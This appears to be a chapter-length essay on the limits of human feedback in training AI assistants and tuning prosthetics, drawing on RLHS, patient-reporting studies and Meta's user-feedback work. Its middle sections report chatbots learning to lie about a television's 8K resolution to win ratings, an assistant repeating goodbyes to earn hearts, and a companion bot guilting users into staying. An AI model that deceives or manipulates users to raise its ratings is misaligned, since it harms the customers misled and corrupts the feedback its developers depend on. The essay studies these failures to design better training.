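When a tool is meant to teach, good results during use can hide a bad effect. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems.

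The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also ask GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same language model but had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The table gives scores out of 100, with the AI groups' scores calculated from the estimated effects.

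| Group | Practice score | Exam score | What students thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 28 | 32 | – |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 | No worse on the exam, and no less learned |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 | Significantly better on the exam |

The opinions in the last column come from surveys at the end of the sessions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes them as overly optimistic. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17% relative to the textbook group, but its users didn't notice any harm. GPT Tutor's users thought they had benefited, but they scored about the same as the textbook group.

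Many students used GPT Base to get answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only about half the time, but the students still solved more practice problems than they would have alone. They may have taken this as a sign that they were learning. They could not see how they would have done on the same exam after practising by themselves.

Both groups of students judged their chatbot's effect too favourably, but their impressions probably ranked the two chatbots correctly. GPT Tutor's users felt they had gained but did about the same as students without AI, while GPT Base's users felt no effect but did worse. Students' opinions might therefore have helped a developer pick the better chatbot, but they would have misled a school deciding whether to allow either one, because the school needed to know how each compared with no AI. The crossword players'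 ratings had the same limitation, even when they identified the best model.

### Rating the forecast or the result

The programmers gave their final estimates after finishing their tasks, and the students gave theirs after the exam, so waiting wasn't enough to make the estimates accurate. Neither group had learned what would have happened without the AI. A later rating is more likely to be accurate if the person has found out something relevant in the meantime, as some Claude users had when they regretted sending messages it had written.

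Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build this idea into training. They divide an exchange with an AI into a conversation and what the user does afterwards, such as buying a product. The user's *utility* is the total benefit from what happens afterwards. Someone who rates the AI straight after the conversation has to predict that benefit, and Liang and colleagues call the prediction the *foresight value*:

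foresight value = sum of (probability the rater gives each possible state of the world × expected utility in that state)

A rating based on the result would instead reflect the *hindsight value*. To estimate it, Liang and colleagues use a *world model*, a model that predicts what happens after the user acts:

hindsight value = sum of (probability the world model gives each possible state of the world × expected utility in that state)

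The conversation affects both values because it influences whether the user buys anything. But it also changes the rater's probabilities in the foresight value, so a chatbot can raise that value by making the rater too optimistic.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and the chatbot's information about one model doesn't mention resolution. There is a 20% chance that the model has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it does and −1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot says the resolution isn't listed, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one says the television has 8K, so the customer becomes 90% sure that it does and buys it.

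| Chatbot | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 |

If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 69% will prefer the dishonest chatbot when they rate the conversation on the spot, but only 35% will when they judge by the hindsight value. Training on the later ratings therefore discourages the lie that training on the immediate ratings would reward.

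Waiting for real results would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results with a world model. The model predicts whether the television has 8K without access to what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still talk the customer into buying the television, but describing it more favourably doesn't change the prediction.

Simulation can work even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. If the model's estimate of the chance of 8K is 30% instead of 20%, the dishonest sale is worth −0.4, and the chatbot still does better by being honest. If the estimate is 60%, the sale is worth 0.2, and the chatbot will learn to push a television that usually disappoints people. Simulation removes the reward for misleading the rater, but the chatbot can still gain from the world model's existing errors.

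An outside rater who believed the claim about 8K would make the same mistake as the customer. Lang and colleagues' raters couldn't see part of what the AI had already done, whereas these raters can't see what will happen next.

### What happened to simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers, and scored each shopper's decision by a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is

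utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

One of their examples has three televisions and a customer who must have 8K and would like to pay as little as possible.

| Decision | Price | 8K? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| Buy C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

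A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought B because it was the cheapest. One trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

All the customers and raters in the training were simulated. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, predicted the result and chose between two chatbots' service. The researchers collected 11,000 such choices for each kind of advice. They then trained small language models either with a reward model, as in standard RLHF, or directly on the choices. The table shows the results for one of these models, Llama 2 7B. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

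| Training method | When the rater gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and a reward model, the chatbot gave terrible advice, yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Since no decision can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their need. Customers of the hindsight version scored far below 1, the score for always buying the cheapest suitable product, but they did better on average than if they had bought nothing.

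The researchers also tried using the small chatbot's own underlying model to predict results. Its predictions were less accurate, and utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but that was still much better than with immediate feedback. They found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

### What happened when people took over

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature or the price, and the chatbot answered with replies it had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether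 to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Asking for ratings later helped a great deal in this experiment. At the end of the conversation, buyers rated the two chatbots almost the same. Once they knew what they had bought, their ratings differed by more than a full point.

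Honesty also seems to have made immediate ratings more useful. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, those who were more satisfied before seeing the result also had significantly higher utility. There was no significant link for the other chatbot. Customers who have been told a convincing lie have nothing reliable to base a rating on.

The participants weren't spending their own money on televisions they would have to watch, so the outcome affected them only in a limited way. The researchers also told them the one fact that determined whether their utility was positive or negative, so it is unsurprising that their second ratings followed it. The experiment shows that people revise their ratings when told the relevant result, but not how often they would discover it for themselves.

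To check their simulated raters, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of chatbots. The language model agreed with the majority on all ten pairs, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but a judge that was right 80% of the time would also get all ten pairs right about once in nine attempts. A majority vote also leaves out the customers who disagreed, so the result is weak evidence that the model could stand in for one particular customer.

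### Results that nobody sees

A later rating can be wrong if the person never learns what they missed. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had suitable ones for $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one and said nothing else was suitable. The customer bought it and got the racks they wanted. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer didn't know they could have saved $180, so they had no reason to be disappointed.

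Buyers in this setup learned only about the product they had bought. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight* and warn that it can still reward a chatbot for hiding prices. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the simulated rater learned everything about the options, and found that satisfaction matched utility more closely. Real customers rarely have that much information. People who buy nothing may learn even less, so a chatbot that talks someone out of a good purchase may never get a bad rating for it. Similarly, a prosthesis wearer who can't feel a small energy saving won't necessarily notice it after another month with the leg.

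Other results arrive too late. Liang and colleagues proved that hindsight ratings approach those of someone who could see the whole future as the rater sees more of it. In their model, each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. If the benefit at every step lies between the same limits, the largest share of the total that can fall outside the rater's view after N steps is

γ^(N + 1)

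Suppose each step is a month and the rater looks back after 12 months. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, at most 25% of the possible benefit is still to come. If it counts for 99% as much, up to 88% is still to come. A year may be long enough to judge a television, but not a prosthetic foot that might cause back pain a decade later.

Good advice can also have bad results by chance. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 80% of the time and another's 60%, and a customer tries each adviser once. In 32% of cases, only the better adviser's recommendation will work out, and in 12%, only the worse adviser's will. In the other 56%, both succeed or both fail, so the customer can't tell which adviser is better. A company with thousands of ratings can average out this luck, but an assistant that learns from one person may drop good advice because of one bad result.

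### Memory and changed minds

Even when people experience the whole result, their memory of it can be a poor summary. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) compared the pain patients reported during medical procedures with the pain they remembered afterwards. The remembered pain depended heavily on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and much less on how long the procedure lasted.

Suppose someone tests two settings of a robotic leg for 30 minutes each and rates the discomfort every minute from 0 to 10. With one setting, the rating is 3 every minute. With the other, it is 1 for 29 minutes and 7 in the last minute. The ratings add up to 90 for the steady setting and 36 for the other. But if the wearer remembers each setting as the average of its worst and final minutes, the steady setting gets a 3 and the other a 7. An engineer who asked only at the end would choose the steady setting, which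 caused two and a half times as much total discomfort.

Asking during the experience avoids this. Janwani and colleagues, for example, collected a comfort score every minute. The remembered rating is still useful, because a wearer who dreads the last minute may stop using the leg, and the final memory may predict that better than the total does. An engineer should ask during the walk to learn how it felt, and also ask afterwards to learn whether the person will use the leg again.

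People can also change their standards to fit what they got. A customer who keeps a television without 8K may decide that the picture is fine. If they have watched it for a month and really don't mind, their experience has improved and the later rating is fair. But a customer who would rather not admit to a mistake might give the same score.

A company could partly separate these cases by asking people what they need before giving them advice. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the requirement was fixed in advance, so a buyer who grew fond of the wrong television would still have scored −1. But someone may discover that they never needed 8K, and a system that held them to their original request would count a purchase they are happy with as a failure. Asking why they changed their mind, and whether they would make the same choice for a friend, could help the company decide whether to judge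 the purchase by the original request or by their later satisfaction.

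## On which questions should the affected person have the last word?

Someone who buys a television without 8K and grows fond of it knows better than any engineer how the picture looks to them. But they don't know its resolution better than the engineer does, and they could be wrong about why they like it. They should still decide how much a sharp picture is worth, because they will be the one watching.

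One reason to defer to the affected person is that they usually have the best evidence about how something feels to them. Another is that they have a claim to decide what matters in their own life, even when someone wiser would choose differently. But being affected by something doesn't by itself give them special standing on questions of fact or cause.

### How something feels

Philosophers have long held that people have *privileged access* to their own experience. Descartes could doubt that the outside world existed, but not that he seemed to see it. In a more modest, everyday case, a prosthetist has to infer a jolt at the heel from the way someone walks, while the wearer feels it. If the wearer says it hurts and the prosthetist sees no sign of pain, the prosthetist has no better evidence for overruling them.

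Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are bad at describing their experience even when they reflect calmly and carefully. The eye picks up fine detail only in a patch about the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length, but most people he asks think they see a wide area of their desk clearly at any moment. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side has to move it almost to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen.

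This doesn't prove that the edges look blurred, since the mind might fill in the detail. But when people practise attending to the edges without looking at them, most conclude that they had been wrong about their own experience, so either their first answer or their second must be mistaken.

Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. At a 2002 seminar, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing questions such as whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond mental images and emotions. At the end, 17 said it does and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own experience.

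One reply is that a report of how things seem can't be false. Schwitzgebel answers that "seems" has two meanings. Someone who says "it seems the Democrats will lose" is giving an opinion about an election, not describing an experience. Similarly, a wearer who says a prosthetic foot "feels unstable" may be reporting a wobble or predicting that the foot will give way on the stairs. The prediction could be wrong even if nobody can fault the report.

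These doubts give only limited reason to distrust ordinary ratings. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can hardly be badly mistaken about a vivid pain. Most of his examples concern the general structure of experience, whereas a wearer only has to say whether this step hurt more than the last one. Even when people do misjudge their own experience, it doesn't follow that observers judge it better.

Eric Schwitzgebel's best example of an observer who knows a person's feelings better than the person does, in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection", is his wife. She tells him he is angry about having to wash the dishes again. He looks inward, sincerely finds no anger, and is usually wrong. But she can see his face and has known him for years, unlike a paid rater with a transcript. A company should therefore take people's word on pain and comfort. It should treat "I wasn't annoyed" as good evidence,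 though someone close to the person could still reasonably question it.

### Symptoms that clinicians don't record

Medical researchers have tested what happens when observers report patients' feelings for them. According to *The Missing Patient Voice in Drug-Safety Reporting* (Basch, 2010), FDA guidance at the time called for patients to report their own pain when a company wanted to claim that its drug relieved pain. When pain was a suspected side effect, however, clinicians normally interpreted and recorded it. Yet on the labels of drugs for five common conditions, between 38% and 54% of the listed side effects were symptoms that patients could have reported.

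Clinicians miss many of the symptoms their patients experience. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three cancer trials in which physicians under-reported symptoms in 41% to 74% of cases, and severe symptoms in 13% to 50%. In *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*, about half of 127 patients reported pain four weeks after their first cycle of chemotherapy, while their physicians recorded it in 4%.

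How often clinicians rate a symptom as less severe than the patient does depends on the symptom. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* found that, at the end of treatment in a breast cancer trial, this happened in from 4.6% of cases for vomiting to 70.8% for mucositis, a painful inflammation of the mouth's lining. Vomiting is hard to overlook, but a clinician has to ask how sore a patient's mouth is. The comparison is rough because clinicians and patients used different scales. Also, if few patients vomited, clinicians had few chances to understate it.

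Patients may have the best access to what they feel and still have reasons not to report it. In *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Symptom Monitoring During Outpatient Chemotherapy*, both patients and clinicians said that patients often played down their symptoms. Some patients thought they should tough it out. Clinicians suspected that others feared having their dose lowered, although no patient interviewed said so.

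*Remote Oncology Care* describes a trial in which Basch and his colleagues tested whether hearing directly from patients improves their care. They randomly assigned 766 people with advanced cancer either to usual care or to weekly emails asking them to report 12 common symptoms online. Nurses received an alert when a patient reported a severe or sharply worse symptom, and doctors saw a summary of the reports at each visit.

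| Result | Patients reported online | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life improved | 34% | 18% |
| Visited the emergency department | 34% | 41% |
| Median survival | 31.2 months | 26.0 months |

*Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* reviews another trial that found a survival gain of seven months and one that found no significant difference. Basch's trial tested a whole service, including how nurses responded to the reports, so it doesn't prove that each report was accurate. But it does suggest that clinicians miss useful information when they rely on what comes up at appointments.

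Clinicians' reports were mostly better than patients' at predicting who would die in a study Basch cites, which followed 163 people having chemotherapy for lung cancer. When a clinician judged that a patient could no longer work or carry on normal activity, that patient's risk of death was about 6.4 times as high as other patients'. When patients judged the same of themselves, their risk was only 1.4 times as high, an increase that could be due to chance. Patients' reports of their symptoms did match their day-to-day general health more closely than clinicians' reports did, which is partly to be expected because the patients also rated their general health. Patients are the authority on how exhausted they feel, but what that exhaustion means for their survival is a medical question.

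### Why people chose what they chose

People are also poor authorities on the causes of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

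Nisbett and Bellows ran a more elaborate experiment in which women read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during her interview, or would be meeting the reader later. The readers then said how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much such details would affect their own judgments. The table shows how closely the readers' answers correlated with the details' actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

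| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation with actual effects | Correlation with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers were applying the same common-sense theories as the outsiders, not observing their own thinking, and were right when those theories were right. For example, most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent, but few would guess that expecting to meet a person makes them seem nicer.

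That conclusion is probably too strong. Each correlation compares only five effects, and critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that people's accounts of their thinking can be very valuable when researchers combine them with other data.

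Even so, if a user says they disliked a reply because it was curt, an engineer shouldn't assume that longer replies will help. The user did dislike the reply, but their explanation may be no better than a stranger's guess. The engineer could test this explanation by randomly varying how curt the replies are and seeing whether the ratings change. The stocking experiment also shows that a choice can be sincere without revealing anything about the product, since rearranging the identical pairs would have changed which one people called best.

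### When people judge themselves

People sometimes ask an assistant about themselves, such as whether they were unreasonable or whether their novel is any good. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, and less accurately on traits that carry praise or blame.

Vazire's 165 volunteers rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. To check these ratings, Vazire gave the volunteers an IQ test, watched who took charge in a group discussion, and filmed each of them giving a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then looked for nervous movements in the videos (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study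 finds*, 2010).

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that the volunteers were more accurate than their friends about their own anxiety and self-esteem, while the friends were more accurate about the volunteers' intelligence and creativity. Both groups did about equally well on talkativeness and assertiveness.

The friends rated the volunteers' intelligence higher than the volunteers rated their own, but they still tended to rate the most intelligent people highest. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relation to their actual intelligence. Asking everyone to be more modest therefore wouldn't have made the self-ratings more accurate.

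A later test supports the prediction about inner traits better than the one about flattering traits. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 448 pupils aged about 14 or 18. Only the pupils could judge how well they managed their own emotions. But both they and their classmates judged their creativity with some accuracy, and classmates were clearly more accurate only about the younger pupils' verbal ability.

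Vazire's results also don't justify handing these questions to paid raters. The friends had watched the volunteers for months or years, while a rater may see only one conversation, in which the user describes their own behaviour. If Maya wants to know whether she is hard to work with, a colleague is a better judge than a stranger or Maya herself.

### Who decides what matters?

A prosthetist can tell a wearer how much a faster but harsher prosthetic foot raises the risk of back pain, but no measurement shows how much added risk the extra speed is worth to the wearer.

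In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving such decisions to the person affected. He argued that adults care more about their own lives than anyone else does and know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. When the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. Others may advise, warn and even plead, but the person makes the final decision, as long as it mainly affects their own life. They can also decide to rely on someone else, as the wearer who deferred to the prosthetist did.

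Mill made an exception for mistakes. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, the official may pull them back. This doesn't violate their liberty, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. Likewise, a customer who needs 8K but buys a television without it because a chatbot lied did not choose to go without 8K in any sense that others should respect. Correcting the lie helps the customer get what they wanted.

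Manipulation is harder to identify because it doesn't have to involve a false statement. A companion chatbot might say something sad whenever a lonely user tries to log off. One test is whether the user would object if they understood how the chatbot was influencing them. If they would, their decision to stay is poor evidence of what they value. But successful manipulation will lead some people to say they don't mind.

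An overseer can misuse any of these exceptions by calling a choice they dislike a mistake. Someone who prefers cake to a longer life may know all the relevant facts. Anyone who wants to override a choice should therefore have to identify which fact the person has got wrong and, if there is time, tell them. If the person understands and still makes the same choice, the disagreement is about values, and Mill's argument favours the person. He thought an adult in a fit state to decide should be warned about a merely risky bridge and then be free to cross it.

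### Who should say how bad a disability is?

Health economists face a version of this problem when they score the quality of life with an illness. In the study Basch cites, lung cancer patients answered questions about their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and anxiety. The researchers then combined the answers into a single score, using the American public's preferences to decide how much each problem should lower it.

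People with an illness or disability often rate life with it higher than the public does. *Whose quality of life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) gives the example of kidney dialysis. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

Neither set of values always favours the patients. A treatment that keeps someone on dialysis alive for ten more years is worth 10 × 0.56, or 5.6 years of full health, by the patients' valuation, but only 3.9 by the public's. A treatment that cures someone who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis is worth 10 × (1 − 0.56), or 4.4 years, by the patients' valuation and 6.1 by the public's. If a health service adopts the patients' numbers, it will spend more on keeping them alive and less on curing them.

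The public may misjudge life on dialysis because people imagine the hours on the machine and forget the meals, friends and work that fill the rest of the week. They also underestimate how far people adapt. But patients may partly be using the rating scale differently, so that "good" comes to mean good for someone on dialysis. Or they may have given up hopes they would be glad to have back.

Patients should have the last word on what life on dialysis is like. The public has a better claim to a say in how a health service divides its budget, because taxpayers fund the service and any of them could fall ill, but they should hear from patients first. An engineer tuning one person's device or assistant usually has no shared budget to divide, so the public's view of what should bother that person should count for little.

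### People who can't answer, or whose answers have changed

Babies and some people with severe dementia or brain injuries can't say how something feels, so observers have to rely on signs such as a wince or a refusal to eat. Since clinicians overlook symptoms even in patients who can speak, a calm face is weak evidence that a silent patient is comfortable. To judge what a person values, carers can draw on what the person said earlier, but this may conflict with how they behave now. A man who always despised television may seem happy watching cartoons after he develops dementia. His smile is good evidence that he is enjoying them, and it would be hard to justify switching them off for the sake of an opinion he no longer holds. An earlier refusal of major surgery deserves more weight, because he made it when he could understand what was at stake.

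A different problem arises when the system has changed what people want. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, under little outside pressure, and then came to agree more with what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. People who hadn't gone through this process remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

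A company therefore can't find out whether its assistant has changed people's preferences just by asking them. It would have to record what they wanted before they used the assistant and later compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

A change in users' preferences isn't necessarily bad, since a good music teacher also changes what people like. The company should be most suspicious when the change makes its own job easier. Suppose an assistant gives shallow answers and users gradually stop wanting deeper ones. Their ratings will rise even though the answers haven't improved, so the company shouldn't count the rise as success. If users can see both kinds of answer and still prefer the shallow ones, the company has more reason to respect their new preference.

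An assistant affects some people who never use it, such as the other person in a quarrel when the assistant takes the user's side. Maya's authority over her own feelings doesn't extend to her friend's, and Mill's argument doesn't cover conduct that harms other people.

An outside rater who has heard only Maya's account can't speak for the friend either, but can check whether the assistant suggested asking the friend what happened. Researchers could go further by recruiting both people in a real quarrel and asking each, a few weeks later, how the advice affected them.

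The friend's answers would need the same scrutiny as Maya's. The friend knows best how much the quarrel hurt them, but may be wrong about who started it. If Maya knows the facts and still wants to end the friendship, that is her decision, even if the friend is hurt.

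## How can the two kinds of feedback be combined?

A user can say how much a quarrel hurt her, and a tool log can show what the assistant did, but the assistant usually learns from a single score for each reply. Engineers who collect judgments from several sources therefore need a rule for combining them. The obvious rule is to average the judgments, giving more weight to the more consistent sources.

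### Weighting by consistency

The standard version is *inverse-variance weighting*, in which each judge's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of the judge's random error. For a wearer and a prosthetist,

wearer's weight = (1/σ_wearer²) / (1/σ_wearer² + 1/σ_prosthetist²)

In Shepherd and Rouse's experiment, wearers' answers varied by 5.6% and prosthetists' by 23%. An engineer who treats both figures as percentages of the same stiffness would give the wearer's answer 94% of the weight. Adding the prosthetist's answer cuts the random error only from 5.6% to 5.4%. Matching one wearer's precision would take the average of about 17 independent prosthetists' answers, because (23/5.6)² is 16.9.

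No other weighted average has less random error, provided that the judges' errors are independent. But this average is a good estimate only if everyone is judging the same thing and nobody's judgments are consistently too high or too low. Two people timing the same walk with stopwatches roughly meet these conditions. The prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer on average than the wearers did, so those two groups didn't meet them.

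Suppose a wearer settles on 79 units of stiffness and every prosthetist settles on about 100. With one prosthetist, the weighted average is 80. With 17 it is about 90, and with 100 it is 97. The foot gets stiffer only because the engineer hired more prosthetists, even though the wearer hasn't changed their mind and nobody has learned anything about which stiffness is better.

Averaging shrinks random error but leaves a shared offset untouched:

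typical error of an average of n judges = √(offset² + σ²/n)

If the aim is to find the stiffness the wearer prefers, one prosthetist typically misses by 35%, the average of 17 prosthetists misses by 27%, and the average of a thousand still misses by 26%. But if the aim is to protect the wearer's back and the prosthetists are right about how to do that, the wearer's answers have the constant offset, and asking the wearer a thousand more times won't remove it.

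Observers can also share errors that vary from one walk to the next. When a wearer hides a change in stiffness by bending the knee differently, everyone watching may miss it together. If the errors of any two observers correlate at ρ, then n observers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, 17 observers are worth about four, and no number of observers is worth more than five. The engineer could never reach the 17 needed to match the wearer.

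Subtracting the offset doesn't solve this, because the offset varied so much between wearers. The engineer would have to measure it by asking each wearer, and would then no longer need the prosthetist's estimate of that wearer's preference.

### A floor under the measurements

Instead of averaging the two sources, an engineer can use them for different purposes. Choe and colleagues did this with their data from stroke patients. They looked for the setting each patient would like best, but penalised settings that made the patient's walking worse than it was with no stimulation at all. Each setting *a*, meaning a particular timing and strength of the current, gets the score

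score(a) = P(a) + α × sum of the penalties g_j(a)

g_j(a) = (|w_j| / σ_j) × min(M_j(a), 0)

The symbols mean the following:

- P(a) is how much the model predicts the patient will like the setting, where 0 is the patient's average and 1 is their favourite.
- M_j(a) is the predicted change in gait measure j from unassisted walking, with positive numbers for improvements.
- min(M_j(a), 0) equals the change if it is negative and zero otherwise, so a setting that does no harm has no penalty.
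- w_j is how heavily measure j counts in a formula that reproduces the patient's preferences.
- σ_j is how much the measure normally varies when the patient walks unassisted, which puts different measures on a common scale.
- α sets the overall strength of the penalties.

The table covers three invented settings with one measure, forward push. In each, |w|/σ is 10 and α is 3, so each unit of lost push subtracts 30 points.

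| Setting | Preference | Change in push | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.03 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.01 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.1 |

The patient's favourite, A, loses to B because it weakens their push. If α were below 1, the penalty would be too small and A would win. C never wins, however large α is, because push above the unassisted level earns nothing. An ordinary weighted sum that added 30 points for each unit of push gained and subtracted 30 for each unit lost would score A, B and C at 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. It would choose C, which the patient likes less than an average setting.

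It also makes sense to set the minimum on the measurement rather than the preference, because a gait measure has a natural zero (how the person walks without help) and a score fitted to people's choices does not.

With α at about 3.2 and one protected measure, the median predicted preference was 1.00, compared with −0.40 when the researchers tuned for the measure alone. At least half the patients would therefore have kept a setting they liked about as much as their favourite. With ten measures, the median rose from −0.12 to 0.55. The floors also protected the measures fairly well. On a scale where 0 is unassisted walking and 1 is the best achievable, a quarter of the outcomes were at or below −0.62 when the researchers tuned for preference alone. Protecting one measure raised that figure to 0.05, and protecting ten raised it from −0.43 to −0.01.

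Every added measure rules out more settings, so the patients' preferences were met significantly less well with ten measures than with one. An engineer who protects everything measurable may leave no setting that the patient likes. Some patients also needed much stronger penalties than others before all their measures stayed above the floor.

Like the study's other results, these gains come from offline modelling, and the researchers used the same models to choose the balanced settings and to score them. The floor applies to the model's predicted gain in push, which may be wrong. If the model predicts a gain of 0.01 and its typical error is 0.03, the setting has a 37% chance of reducing push. A cautious engineer would require the prediction to exceed zero by some margin.

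Choe and colleagues protected the measures that best explained each patient's preferences, and these aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for recovery. Their method would protect forward push only if push helped predict what that patient liked. A clinic would do better to choose the measures on medical grounds.

A floor rules out some harms, but the wearer may still have to choose among the remaining settings. Janwani and colleagues point out that people's priorities change, so someone who normally walks efficiently may want speed when late for a meeting. They searched for the best compromises among the settings of three exoskeleton controls and found that these lay roughly along a single line, from most comfortable to most efficient. A wearer could move along such a line with one dial, and an engineer could block off the part below the floor.

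### Adding users' hearts to experts' ratings

Companies that train chatbots usually add their feedback signals together. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta combined users' reactions with expert judgment. Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

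| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores fell too, partly because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones.

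The helpfulness score comes from a model of experts' preferences, so a lower score doesn't prove that the replies were less useful. Some users may have preferred a warmer assistant to a more thorough one, but few would have wanted the repeated goodbyes.

Before this training, the hearts model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts. The model still predicted correctly that the new versions would earn more hearts, but the assistant now earned them in a different way.

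Han and colleagues instead suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye might meet that condition at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Floors for language models

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, sets a similar limit on harm. Engineers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general version, in which some aims are constraints and the user's own priorities set the weights among the rest.

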